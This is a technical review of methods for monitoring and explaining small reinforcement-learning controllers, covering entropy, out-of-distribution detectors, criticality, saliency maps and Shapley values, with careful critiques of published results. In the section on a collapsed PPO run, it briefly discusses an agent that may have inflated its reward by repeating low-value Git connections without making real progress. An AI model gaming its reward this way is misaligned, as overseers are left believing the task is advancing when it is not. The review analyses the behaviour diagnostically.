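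The better detector is very unlikely to owe its success to confidence gained from experience, because the first of about 150 training updates came after roughly 17,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the total. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers first learn general features of the images and later concentrate on those that matter for playing well. They did not test this, and a network with eight named inputs has no such layers. To use the early detector, an engineer would also have to run an old copy of the policy beside the controller, and would be measuring the entropy of that copy rather than of the policy in control.

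An AUC of 0.74 is also less useful than it may sound. Suppose the scores for familiar and unfamiliar states follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives false alarms in 5 per cent of familiar states. The detector would catch 23 per cent of unfamiliar states, compared with 12 per cent at an AUC of 0.63. If one state in a hundred is unfamiliar, about one alarm in 22 would be genuine, even with an AUC of 0.74.

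The labels may be part of the problem. A new level can contain a stretch of flat ground that looks much like one from training, and a policy that has learned to handle it should have low entropy there. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how the detector behaves when a policy generalises well. A Gaussian policy with a constant spread has the same entropy in every state, so the AUC must be exactly 0.5.

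### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. The detector measures how much their outputs differ, on the assumption that the outputs are similar where there were training data and diverge where there were none. Suppose five policies for the cart give mean commands between −0.98 and −1.02 at x = 2, and between −1.9 and −5.0 at x = 10, far outside their training range. The commands clearly differ at x = 10, but the entropy of each policy is −0.88 nats at both values of x.

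*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared ensembles with two methods that use a single network and need less computation. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the calculation with randomly chosen units switched off and measures the spread of the outputs. Monte Carlo DropConnect switches off individual weights instead. The tasks included Cart-Pole and Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a pole upright. The researchers changed gravity, masses, lengths or forces, and tested the methods on versions in which the trained agent failed.

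The table shows each method's highest mean AUC over five trials, in whichever altered version suited it best.

| Task | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pendulum | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro rank the ensemble first on Cart-Pole, partly because its best single trial scored 0.993, only slightly above DropConnect's 0.992. With a pole four times the normal length, the two methods had almost the same mean score, but the ensemble's scores varied less between trials. On Pendulum, the ensemble was the weakest of the three methods. On the image-based game Pong, it beat DropConnect on 7 of 11 kinds of image corruption, by a wide margin when the image was blurred.

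None of these agents used PPO. Cart-Pole and Pong used deep Q-networks, and Pendulum used DDPG, whose policy is deterministic. The benchmark did not include policy entropy, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble would beat entropy on a small PPO controller. Five copies of the lander's actor would have only 24,330 parameters in total, so running them would take little compute, but each copy needs its own training run. PPO policies may also disagree in familiar states. If some networks learned to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their commands would differ even though each network had been trained extensively on similar states.

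### Faults that develop over many steps

When a cart has an unusually long pole, its physics are different, but it still starts each episode in an ordinary position. A detector that looks at one state at a time cannot detect the change until the cart reaches an unusual state. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such faults from sensor faults, which change the readings but not the physics.

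They argue that common tests overstate how well detectors work. Many tests add fresh random noise at every step, whereas dirt on a camera lens causes similar errors for a long time. Many detectors also score each step separately and ignore evidence that builds up over several steps.

In one test, agents trained with constant background noise, which changed partway through an episode from independent errors to errors that depended on earlier ones. A leading detector, an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state and flags large prediction errors, did little better than guessing. Its average AUC was 0.59 when the noise affected the readings and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. It did better only with one kind of sensor noise on Reacher, a simulated arm, where its AUC averaged 0.84.

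The paper's own detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics such as peaks and correlations from the last ten steps and looks for unusual combinations. It had the best AUC in 28 of the 30 comparisons on Cart-Pole, Reacher and the two-link pendulum Acrobot. This is partly to be expected, because its statistics include the correlations that the test changed. On severe faults from older benchmarks, such as a large constant push, the prediction ensemble usually won. In Cart-Pole, the ensemble detected these faults in 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER needed at least 50.

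Both detectors used the same rule to turn scores into alarms. The rule, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Aₜ is the current score and Ā its average in normal operation. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, here set for false alarms in 1 per cent of normal episodes. Entropy could serve as the score. If it averages 0.40 nats normally and 0.45 after a fault, S grows by about 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps, although no single reading would stand out. Nasvytis and colleagues did not try this with entropy, and it can only help if the fault changes the average.

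Their results also show that a high AUC does not guarantee a timely alarm. When a severe fault scaled the commands in Reacher, the prediction ensemble had an AUC of 0.95, but with the alarm rule it took an average of 197 steps to respond. The test counted an undetected fault as about 200 steps, so although the scores ranked abnormal steps above normal ones, they seldom produced an alarm in time. An entropy detector with an AUC of 0.74 would also need to have its alarm delay measured.

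### States where the choice of action matters

An engineer may care less about whether a state is new than about whether a mistake there would be expensive. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of return if random actions replace the policy's actions for n steps:

c(t, n) = E[R under π] − E[R under π′].

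Here π is the policy and R is the discounted return from time t. The altered policy π′ chooses uniformly among all actions for n steps and then follows π again.

The cart's criticality has an exact value once its moves have limits. Suppose one random move is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2 metres. Combining this with the action-value formula gives

c = 0.839x² + 3.24.

A random move loses 3.24 reward on average when the cart is on the mark and 6.60 when it is two metres away. The policy's entropy is −0.88 nats in both states, so it can't show in which state a random move loses more.

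For most controllers, estimating criticality requires simulation. Grushin and colleagues restart the simulator at the chosen moment, let the policy continue, and compare its return with the returns from many runs that begin with random actions. To save time, they stop each run after h steps. If rewards are similar throughout, this omits about γ^h of the loss, so with γ = 0.99 a run needs 459 steps to keep the omitted share below 1 per cent. The method is practical for analysis but too slow for a live monitor.

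A live monitor needs a proxy that is quick to compute and tends to rise with true criticality. For agents with action probabilities, Grushin and colleagues used the gap between the largest and smallest log-probability. They mentioned entropy as another option but did not test it.

The log-probability gap and the entropy can give conflicting results. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the policy gives probabilities of 0.499 to left, 0.499 to right and 0.002 to straight on. The entropy is 0.71 nats, nearly two-thirds of the maximum for three actions, which suggests that the choice is fairly unimportant. The gap is 5.5, which correctly reflects how strongly the policy avoids the obstacle. Both measures can mislead in a state where one action is only slightly better than the others. Without an entropy bonus, training can keep making that action more likely until the policy almost always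 chooses it, even though the choice matters little.

The experiments used agents that play the Atari games Pong and the shooting game Beamrider from images. One type of agent was trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method, and the other with APE-X, a form of deep Q-learning. For the APE-X agents, the proxy was the gap between the largest and smallest action values. For each combination of game and agent, the researchers collected 1,000 moments and estimated the true criticality for 1 to 32 random actions.

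Grushin and colleagues describe the link between proxy and true criticality as noisy and weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action usually had little effect unless the proxy was above 5. Even at the highest proxy values, many moments had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, the agent played almost perfectly, with an average score between 20 and 21 out of 21, yet true criticality didn't rise steadily with the proxy. The proxy underestimated the importance of moments where its value was between 4 and 8.

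### Safety margins from a weak proxy

Grushin and colleagues convert the proxy into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance. To be cautious, they estimate the loss for each proxy value as the level that 95 per cent of similar moments stay below, rather than the average. A poor proxy makes the margins small, so the monitor triggers requests for help too often. In tests on 200 held-out moments per combination, the calculated limit held between 93 and 100 per cent of the time. These rates are averages over many moments, so they don't guarantee that the limit will hold in a rare kind of state where the proxy is badly wrong.

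The margins shrank before failures. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the A3C agent in Beamrider had an average margin of 3.1 random actions over whole episodes, but one step before its ship was destroyed the average was 0.5. At that step, the proxy was in the top 5 per cent of its values in 47 per cent of the A3C agent's losses and 22 per cent of the APE-X agent's. An alarm that went off at random 5 per cent of the time would have caught about 5 per cent of losses.

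Grushin and colleagues conclude from the 47 per cent figure that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent almost half of the agent's losses. But no supervisor intervened during the experiment, and one step before destruction may be too late. The result also isn't evidence that the proxy tracks true criticality, because when the policy is about to make a fatal mistake, random actions may do no worse, and true criticality is then low by definition. The proxy worked in those cases because it was high in situations where a good policy's choice would have mattered.

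An engineer can't directly apply this proxy to a continuous PPO controller, because a Gaussian has no smallest log-probability. If the controller is small and the simulator is fast, the engineer can instead calculate true criticality in advance for a grid of states and look up the value for the nearest state during operation.

### A PPO run whose entropy collapsed

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, used entropy to diagnose training. Their agent learned to attack a simulated network of 500 machines by choosing discrete actions, such as probing a machine or connecting to a service. They trained it with PPO for 50 episodes and recorded its entropy and its logit margin, the difference between the two highest raw scores.

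During episodes 1 to 18, entropy was high, the margin was near zero and the reward was improving. Around episodes 19 to 25, entropy fell almost to zero and the margin rose sharply, but the reward kept improving and deteriorated only later. From episode 18, one action dominated for about ten episodes. From episode 28 until the end, the agent mostly connected to a Git service, which stores code.

Goel and colleagues call this a "causal ordering" and describe the fall in reward as a symptom of the change in the policy. The order of events is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it. They did not intervene on the entropy, and they don't say how many runs showed the pattern.

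Something else could have caused both changes. An overly large update could have made the policy nearly deterministic and pushed it towards a poor strategy. The reward could also have been the cause. Goel and colleagues note in their introduction that agents can inflate their reward by repeating low-value actions, such as connecting to Git. An agent that found such a shortcut would become more certain and earn more for a while without getting any further into the network.

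The logit margin adds little independent evidence, because it comes from the same action scores as the entropy. With 15 actions and a margin of 7, the top action must have a probability of at least

1/(1 + 14e⁻⁷) = 0.987,

so the entropy has to be low.

Entropy also normally falls in successful training. It fell in the eight CoinRun runs that reached the maximum return, and Goel and colleagues list entropy decay as a sign of convergence. A useful warning would have to distinguish harmful falls from normal ones, and testing this requires many runs of both kinds and a count of false alarms.

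To test whether falling entropy causes the collapse, the engineer could save the agent at episode 18 and continue training with several entropy-bonus weights, using many seeds for each. If a larger bonus kept the entropy up and the reward no longer collapsed, the loss of randomness would be a plausible cause. If the reward collapsed even with the entropy kept up, falling entropy would at most be an early symptom. Because the bonus also changes what the policy learns, the engineer could also run a comparison with smaller updates and the original bonus.

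### The entropy bonus, clipping and deterministic control

The bonus weight affects the final entropy of a policy with discrete actions, just as it did for the cart. For a single decision with advantages Aᵢ and bonus weight β, the probabilities that maximise the expected advantage plus the bonus are proportional to exp(Aᵢ/β). Suppose there are two actions and the advantage of one is 0.05 higher. With β = 0.01, the policy chooses the better action 99.3 per cent of the time and the entropy is 0.04 nats. With β = 0.05, the policy chooses it 73 per cent of the time and the entropy is 0.58 nats, although the decision is equally important in both cases. In PPO code that standardises the advantages, the effective strength of the bonus also changes with the spread of the advantages in each batch.

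An entropy bonus can keep entropy high during training even when the policy is learning nothing, so steady entropy doesn't mean the run is going well. If the engineer reduces the bonus weight on a schedule, the schedule may determine when entropy falls. An entropy curve is hard to interpret without a record of the bonus weight.

Clipping can hide the kind of fixation that Goel and colleagues observed, because the entropy formula does not include the actuator's limits. For example, the lander's main-engine command, which has a maximum of 1, could keep a standard deviation of 0.5 while its mean rises during training.

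| Mean command | Commands clipped to full throttle | Entropy from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 per cent | 0.73 nats |
| 1 | 50 per cent | 0.73 nats |
| 2 | 98 per cent | 0.73 nats |

The logged entropy stays the same while the controller goes from varied commands to almost constant full throttle. An entropy bonus could even raise it, because once nearly every sample is above the limit, a wider spread increases the bonus but hardly changes what the engine does. Counting how many commands reach a limit would reveal the change immediately.

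A deterministic controller's behaviour isn't random, but the entropy of its underlying action distribution can still be informative if the actions are discrete. When two commands have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the controller always chooses the first, but a small change in a sensor reading could make it switch. High entropy therefore means that the command may be close to changing. The engineer should set any entropy threshold using deterministic runs, because a controller without sampling noise visits different states from those it visited in training.

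### Mutual information between states and actions

Entropy alone can't distinguish a policy that has converged from one that is stuck. Both are nearly certain in every state, but the converged policy still responds to changes in its input. Mutual information measures this response:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

The mutual information between states and actions is H(A) − H(A|S). H(A) is the entropy of the actions pooled across all states, and H(A|S) is the entropy within each state, averaged over states, which for discrete actions is the average policy entropy. Suppose one lander policy always fires the main engine, and another chooses each of its four commands with certainty in a quarter of the states. Both have a policy entropy of zero, but the mutual information is 0 bits for the stuck policy and 2 bits for the responsive one. Goel and colleagues did not calculate mutual information, which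 might have helped them tell fixation from convergence.

Mutual information between readings and commands can also be computed for a deterministic controller, since it needs only a log of both. Like a sensitivity, it doesn't show whether the controller's responses are right.

*Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning* (Reid, Hafez and Nazeri, 2025) measured the mutual information between position and commands for a small PPO policy with two hidden layers of 64 units. The policy moved the tip of a simulated robot arm to a target. The researchers sorted the position relative to the target into 1,000 bins and the commands into 343, then counted how often each combination occurred. The mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits over 200,000 training steps.

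They trained four networks and report detailed results for one, saying that the others showed the same pattern. The arm's performance levelled off after about 75,000 steps, but the mutual information kept rising until the end. One reason could be that each estimate used all the data collected so far, including actions from earlier, more random versions of the policy.

Counting combinations also overestimates mutual information when data are scarce, because some commands appear to go with some states by chance. The first training window had 5,000 samples. With that many, the estimate would be about 0.5 bits even if ten equally common states and 343 equally common commands were unrelated. Much of the starting value of 0.84 bits may therefore come from this overestimation. The later estimates used far more data, so the real rise may have been larger than the reported one.

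Reid and colleagues then froze the policy and added noise to either its sensor readings or its commands. They report that sensor noise causes "pronounced drops in state-action coupling", but their figures don't support this.

| Change in mutual information, in bits | Sensor noise | Command noise |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | −0.058 | +0.003 |
| Action and next state | −0.668 | −0.177 |
| State and next state | −1.83 | −0.80 |

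The noise had a variance of 0.1 in both cases. For a position in metres, this is a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres, or about three times the distance that counted as reaching the target. Yet the mutual information between state and action fell by only 0.058 bits. A small change would be expected if the calculation used the noisy readings that the actor received, because the frozen network still turned each reading into a command by the same rule.

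The relationship between one state and the next changed much more. Reid and colleagues propose using the pattern of changes to tell sensor faults from actuator faults, but the size of this change alone isn't enough. When they increased the variance of the command noise to 1.0, the drop between successive states grew from 0.80 to 1.32 bits, so a severe actuator fault could resemble a milder sensor fault on this measure. The measure also doesn't involve the policy, and an engineer could calculate it from the sensor log alone.

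The monitor used the last 2,000 steps for each estimate. In the example with unrelated states and commands, that sample size would produce an error of about 1.2 bits, far more than the 0.058-bit change. Comparing two windows cancels part of the error, but the error shifts when the controller starts using fewer different commands, as it did here. Since the trained arm reached its target in about four steps, each window covered roughly 500 attempts. A monitor this slow might detect gradual wear, but a lander with a failed sensor would crash long before the window filled with new data.

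## Experiments that change the policy's inputs

An engineer can test whether a sensor reading influences a command by changing the reading, running the actor again and comparing the two outputs. Reward components, value estimates and entropy don't show this. The result depends on what replaces the original reading and on whether the engineer compares single commands or whole runs.

### Blurring part of an image

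In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) developed a version of this experiment for agents that play Atari games from 80-by-80-pixel images. They trained the agents with A3C, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier. In each agent, one large network with convolutional layers and a memory produced both the action scores and the value estimate.

The method blurs a small region of the current image and leaves the rest unchanged. The region's score is

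S = ½‖z − z′‖²,

where z and z′ are the lists of raw action scores before and after blurring. If blurring the ball changes three raw scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, then S = ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction produces a saliency map, in which bright regions are those with high scores. Earlier methods covered part of the image with a grey square, but a square adds edges and colours of its own. Blurring the ball mainly makes its position less certain.

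Greydanus and colleagues made a second map, for the critic, from half the squared change in the value estimate. It often differed from the actor's map. In Space Invaders, an alien became bright in the actor's map when the agent began to aim at it, and in the critic's map when the agent fired and a reward was near. The critic's map shows which inputs influence the predicted return, so it can't replace the actor's map, which shows which inputs influence the choice of action.

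The formula can also give a high score to a change that doesn't affect the action. If a blur raises all four of the lander's raw scores by 1, S is 2, but the softmax probabilities stay the same. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because the maps looked sharper. Comparing probabilities, or the means of a Gaussian policy, avoids the problem.

The researchers tested the saliency method on a case with a known answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the image that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values there. Both groups played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. The method can therefore detect a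 strong dependence on one part of the input, though this was an easy case because the hint alone was enough to choose the action.

### Replacing a sensor reading

Blurring has no obvious equivalent for a list of eight sensor readings, because neighbouring numbers measure different things. The engineer has to choose a replacement value, and the choice can change which input seems most important.

Suppose the lander's main-engine command is 0.2 − 1.5u − 0.7h, where u is vertical speed and h is height. The lander is at h = 1.2 and falling at u = −0.5. During training, height had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and speed had a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows how much the command changes when the engineer replaces one reading. For random replacements, it gives the root-mean-square change.

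| Replacement | Change from speed | Change from height |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Training mean | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Random value from training | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Current value plus noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.035 |

Height seems more important than speed when the replacement is zero, but less important with the other three replacements. A speed of zero means that the lander is hovering, and a height of zero means that it is level with the pad, so neither value marks a reading as missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that a policy won't have learned to treat any fixed placeholder as a sign of missing information unless training included it.

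The lander's leg sensors read only 0 or 1, so switching a reading from 0 to 1 is a better test than replacing it with 0 or the training mean. Replacing a reading of 0 with 0 changes nothing, even if the policy shuts off the engine when the sensor reads 1. The training mean might be 0.1, which the sensor never produces.

The engineer also has to say whether they replace the input before or after rescaling it. If the training code subtracts each input's mean, replacing a rescaled input with zero is the same as replacing the physical input with its training mean.

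### Testing a claim based on a saliency map

A bright region in a saliency map shows only that changing that part of the input changed the policy's output, but researchers often conclude much more. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about game-playing agents, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, researchers took bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

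Some claims were impossible to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims: object X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B. A researcher can then change X and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as the claim implies.

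Atrey and colleagues made these changes in the game itself, using editable versions of Atari games. Blurring or masking pixels can produce an image that would never appear in the game, whereas moving an object in the game produces a normal one. The agents were large image-based networks trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A3C. The study tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

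The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall was bright, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole wall moves sideways. But it dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which contradicts the general claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

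The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, used the on-screen score as a guide through the maze. Saliency maps suggested this because the score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the score's brightness followed almost the same pattern as before. For one kind of saliency map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27.

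The agent's performance changed when the score changed, so the map had correctly marked an input that affected behaviour. However, its brightness didn't show how the agent used the score or how much harm a false score would do.

Measurements didn't support the third claim, based on visual inspection, that enemies become brighter as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of play, the correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

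Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations by themselves. Greydanus and colleagues used the maps this way in Ms. Pac-Man. A weak agent's maps showed little response to the ghosts, so the researchers inspected the reward and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. The evidence for this came from the reward itself, not from the maps. Adding a penalty and retraining the agent would test whether the missing penalty caused the weak response to the ghosts.

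An engineer can test claims about a small controller in the same way. Suppose the leg sensors have high saliency, and someone claims that the policy uses them to detect touchdown and shut off the engines. The engineer can place the simulated lander on the ground at several positions and tilts and check whether the engine command drops each time a leg touches down. Such claims are easier to state with named inputs than with pixels, because the engineer doesn't have to guess which object a group of pixels represents.

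### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miss the importance of inputs that carry the same information. If either of two readings is enough to choose the action, hiding one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among players, avoid this by considering every combination of known and hidden inputs.

Let g(C) be the output when only the inputs in C are known. With two inputs, the Shapley value of the first is

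φ₁ = ½[g(1) − g(∅)] + ½[g(1, 2) − g(2)].

The first bracket is the change in the output when input 1 becomes known before input 2, and the second is the change when input 1 becomes known after input 2. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known.

In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a vehicle passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. To explain its right turn at the first junction, the method needs the probability of turning right under each combination of known inputs.

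| Known inputs | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

With neither input known, the probability is the average over the two junctions, 0.5. The distance alone identifies the junction, so it also gives a probability of 1. The Shapley value of the direction is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and the distance has the same value. The two values add up to the increase from 0.5 to 1.

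For a Gaussian policy, Beechey and colleagues replace the action probability with the mean command. This suits a small PPO controller, but they give no numerical example for continuous actions because such an example would require estimating how often the policy visits different states.

### Replacement values that can occur together

The calculation gave half the credit to the distance, although the vehicle follows the arrows. This is because it replaced the hidden direction only with directions that occur with the known distance. A sign that shows 10 miles always points right, so knowing the distance reveals the direction.

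An alternative is to replace hidden inputs independently of the known ones. With a known distance of 10 miles, the replacement arrow would point left half the time, and the probability of turning right would be 0.5. The direction would have a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance 0. The two calculations therefore give different explanations of the same policy.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticise earlier applications that relied on the independence assumption. This assumption produces combinations of feature values that never occur, such as an arrow pointing left with a distance of 10 miles. For the lander, it might combine both legs touching the ground with a height far above the pad. A network's output for such a state may be arbitrary, because the state never appeared in training.

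The argument for independent replacement is that it gives no credit to an input the policy never uses. Beechey and colleagues (2025) reply that neural networks usually use every input to some degree, so unused inputs are rare. But an engineer may still want to distinguish a very weak influence from a strong one. For the cart with two identical position sensors, realistic replacement splits the credit equally whatever the network's weights, while independent replacement gives all of it to the first sensor when the second has a weight of zero.

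The better choice depends on the question. Realistic replacement measures how much we can learn about the command from each reading in normal operation. To predict what happens when a sensor fails, the engineer should use the value that the failed sensor would produce, even if it is inconsistent with the other readings, because that inconsistency is part of the fault.

Realistic replacement is harder to calculate. Eight inputs give a manageable 2⁸ = 256 combinations of known and hidden readings, but two recorded states rarely share exactly the same height or speed. The engineer can average the policy's output over similar states or train another network to estimate that average. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes such a network. During training, it receives states in which a value outside the normal range replaces each hidden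 reading, and it learns to predict the policy's original output. Because it doesn't receive the hidden readings, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average output over states that match the known readings. Unlike the original policy, this network learns that the special value means "hidden".

A second network can learn to predict the Shapley values themselves, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every state. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both networks can give exact answers if they are flexible enough and training finds the best weights. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice, so the approximations need checking. With eight inputs, the engineer can compare the second network's predictions with the full sum over 256 combinations.

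### Explaining an action, a value or performance

Shapley values can divide the policy's action, the critic's prediction or the agent's actual return among the input features. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues shows that these three attributions can differ.

In one small grid, the best action is always to go north. The four non-final states have values of 8, 8, 9 and 9, depending on how far north the agent is. In a state with a value of 8, knowing the north-south coordinate lowers the predicted value from the average of 8.5 to 8, so this coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the critic's prediction. But hiding it would never change the action or the return, so its Shapley value for performance is zero.

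In noughts and crosses, a square can affect an agent's performance without affecting its value estimate. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, and a draw earns 0, so its value estimate is 0 in every position and every square has a Shapley value of zero for that prediction. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, hiding the opponent's two marks from the agent can make it lose.

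An input can also influence the action without affecting performance. If a driver turns left because of a road sign, but both roads are equally short, the sign affects the turn but not the result. An input's contribution to performance can even be negative. In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, the destination contributed negatively before the pickup, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive to the destination too early.

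To calculate a performance explanation, the engineer must simulate what happens after the policy acts on incomplete information. If each of the 256 combinations needs 385 runs, as in the earlier example of estimating a return, explaining one lander state takes 98,560 runs. An action explanation needs only the actor's outputs.

*BXRL* (2026) points out that an input can be important to the system's dynamics and still have a performance value of zero, if it doesn't help the policy choose a better action. For example, a headwind might reduce the return from every action by the same amount. An engineer needs an explanation of the action to learn why an engine fired, but an explanation of performance to learn which sensor's loss would most reduce the controller's return.

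### Measured comparisons of saliency methods

A saliency method is useful only if the inputs it ranks highest have the most effect. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods, including the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, on deep Q-networks trained on four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game.

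Huber and colleagues' main test starts with an image in which every pixel has been replaced. They restore 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the image, beginning with those that the saliency method ranks highest. After each step, they run the network and record its output for the originally chosen action. If the ranking is good, the output recovers quickly and the area under its curve is large. They ran the test with both black and random replacement pixels because earlier work on image classifiers had found that the choice of replacement strongly affects the result.

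They also measured action values and advantages separately. Suppose a deep Q-network gives two actions values of 51 and 50, and changing part of the image lowers these to 30 and 29. The values change a lot, but the advantage of the first action over the second is still 1. The saliency methods' performance differed considerably between the two measures, so a method that is good at finding what affects the value may be less good at finding what affects the choice.

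Perturbation methods have settings, such as the size of the patch, that users often adjust until the maps look reasonable. This favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tested 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by their scores on the restoration test. Their final comparison therefore used the same kind of test they had used to choose the settings.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent much closer to a small controller. Its Lunar Lander agent was a deep Q-network, not a PPO policy, with eight inputs, four actions and fully connected layers of 64 units. The paper compares seven methods, five of which appear in the table.

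DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by working backwards through the network. Integrated gradients averages slopes along a line between two inputs. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one state. Perturbation saliency adapts the blur method. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then calculates Shapley values for the trees.

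The first two columns of results show how often the agent still chose the same action after the researchers set its most or least important inputs to zero. The last two show how much the network's output changed when the researchers added noise to those inputs. Each score combines results for different numbers of changed inputs.

| Method | Same action, important inputs zeroed | Same action, unimportant inputs zeroed | Change from noise, important inputs | Change from noise, unimportant inputs |
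|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.26 | 4.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.99 | 4.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.93 | 4.38 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.18 | 3.76 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.85 | 5.53 |

A good method scores low in the first and last columns of results and high in the two between them. A random ranking would, on average, give equal scores for important and unimportant inputs. Perturbation saliency did slightly worse than a random ranking in both tests, because the agent kept its action slightly more often when it lost the supposedly important inputs than when it lost the others.

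One possible reason, given by Xiong and colleagues, is that this method measures changes in the outputs for all actions, while the noise test considers only the chosen action. The blur may also contribute if it mixes neighbouring entries in the list, such as a speed and a tilt. The poor result doesn't apply to every network. For an actor-critic agent in a basketball game with 520 inputs, the first two scores for perturbation saliency were 0.364 and 0.687, far better than a random ranking would give.

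The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Of the seven methods, TabularSHAP ranked first and TabularLIME fifth when the researchers replaced inputs with zeros, but the two swapped places when they used noise. Neither ranking is the true one, because the tests use different replacements. The zero test also favours methods that rank inputs already close to zero as unimportant, since zeroing them hardly changes the state.

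TabularSHAP's good scores also call for caution because the method explains the decision trees, which may use the readings differently from the network even when they choose the same action, especially if two readings always change together. Xiong and colleagues defined "most important" in two ways, by the size of the score and by its signed value, and reported the better result for each test, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

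Stability can be measured by making small changes to the input and calculating the relative change in the explanation. On Lunar Lander, DeepSHAP scored 2.62 and perturbation saliency scored 4.88, where lower means more stable. A method that always gave the same ranking would get a perfect score, so a stable explanation can still be wrong.

### States in which the policy keeps its action

An engineer can find how far the state can change before the policy chooses a different action, instead of scoring each input. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for deterministic policies with discrete states.

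In measuring the distance between two states, each unit of change in a numerical reading counts as 1, and so does any change in a category, such as a passenger's location. The search starts at the current state and visits its neighbours, which are the states at a distance of 1. It continues from a neighbour if the policy chooses the same action there, and otherwise stops in that direction.

The robustness region is the connected set of states with the same action. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states with a different action, and they show the smallest changes that would alter the decision. The search runs the policy itself in every state it visits, so the result is exact for the chosen set of states and distance.

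A larger region isn't always better. Elashkin and Grumberg studied deep Q-networks in a taxi task with 500 states. In one state where the taxi should pick up a passenger, the region shrank from nine states before training to three afterwards. The trained agent picked up the passenger whatever the destination was, but not if the taxi or the passenger was somewhere else. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south, the region grew from one state for a half-trained agent, which chose the wrong direction, to 125 states for the fully trained agent, which chose the right one.

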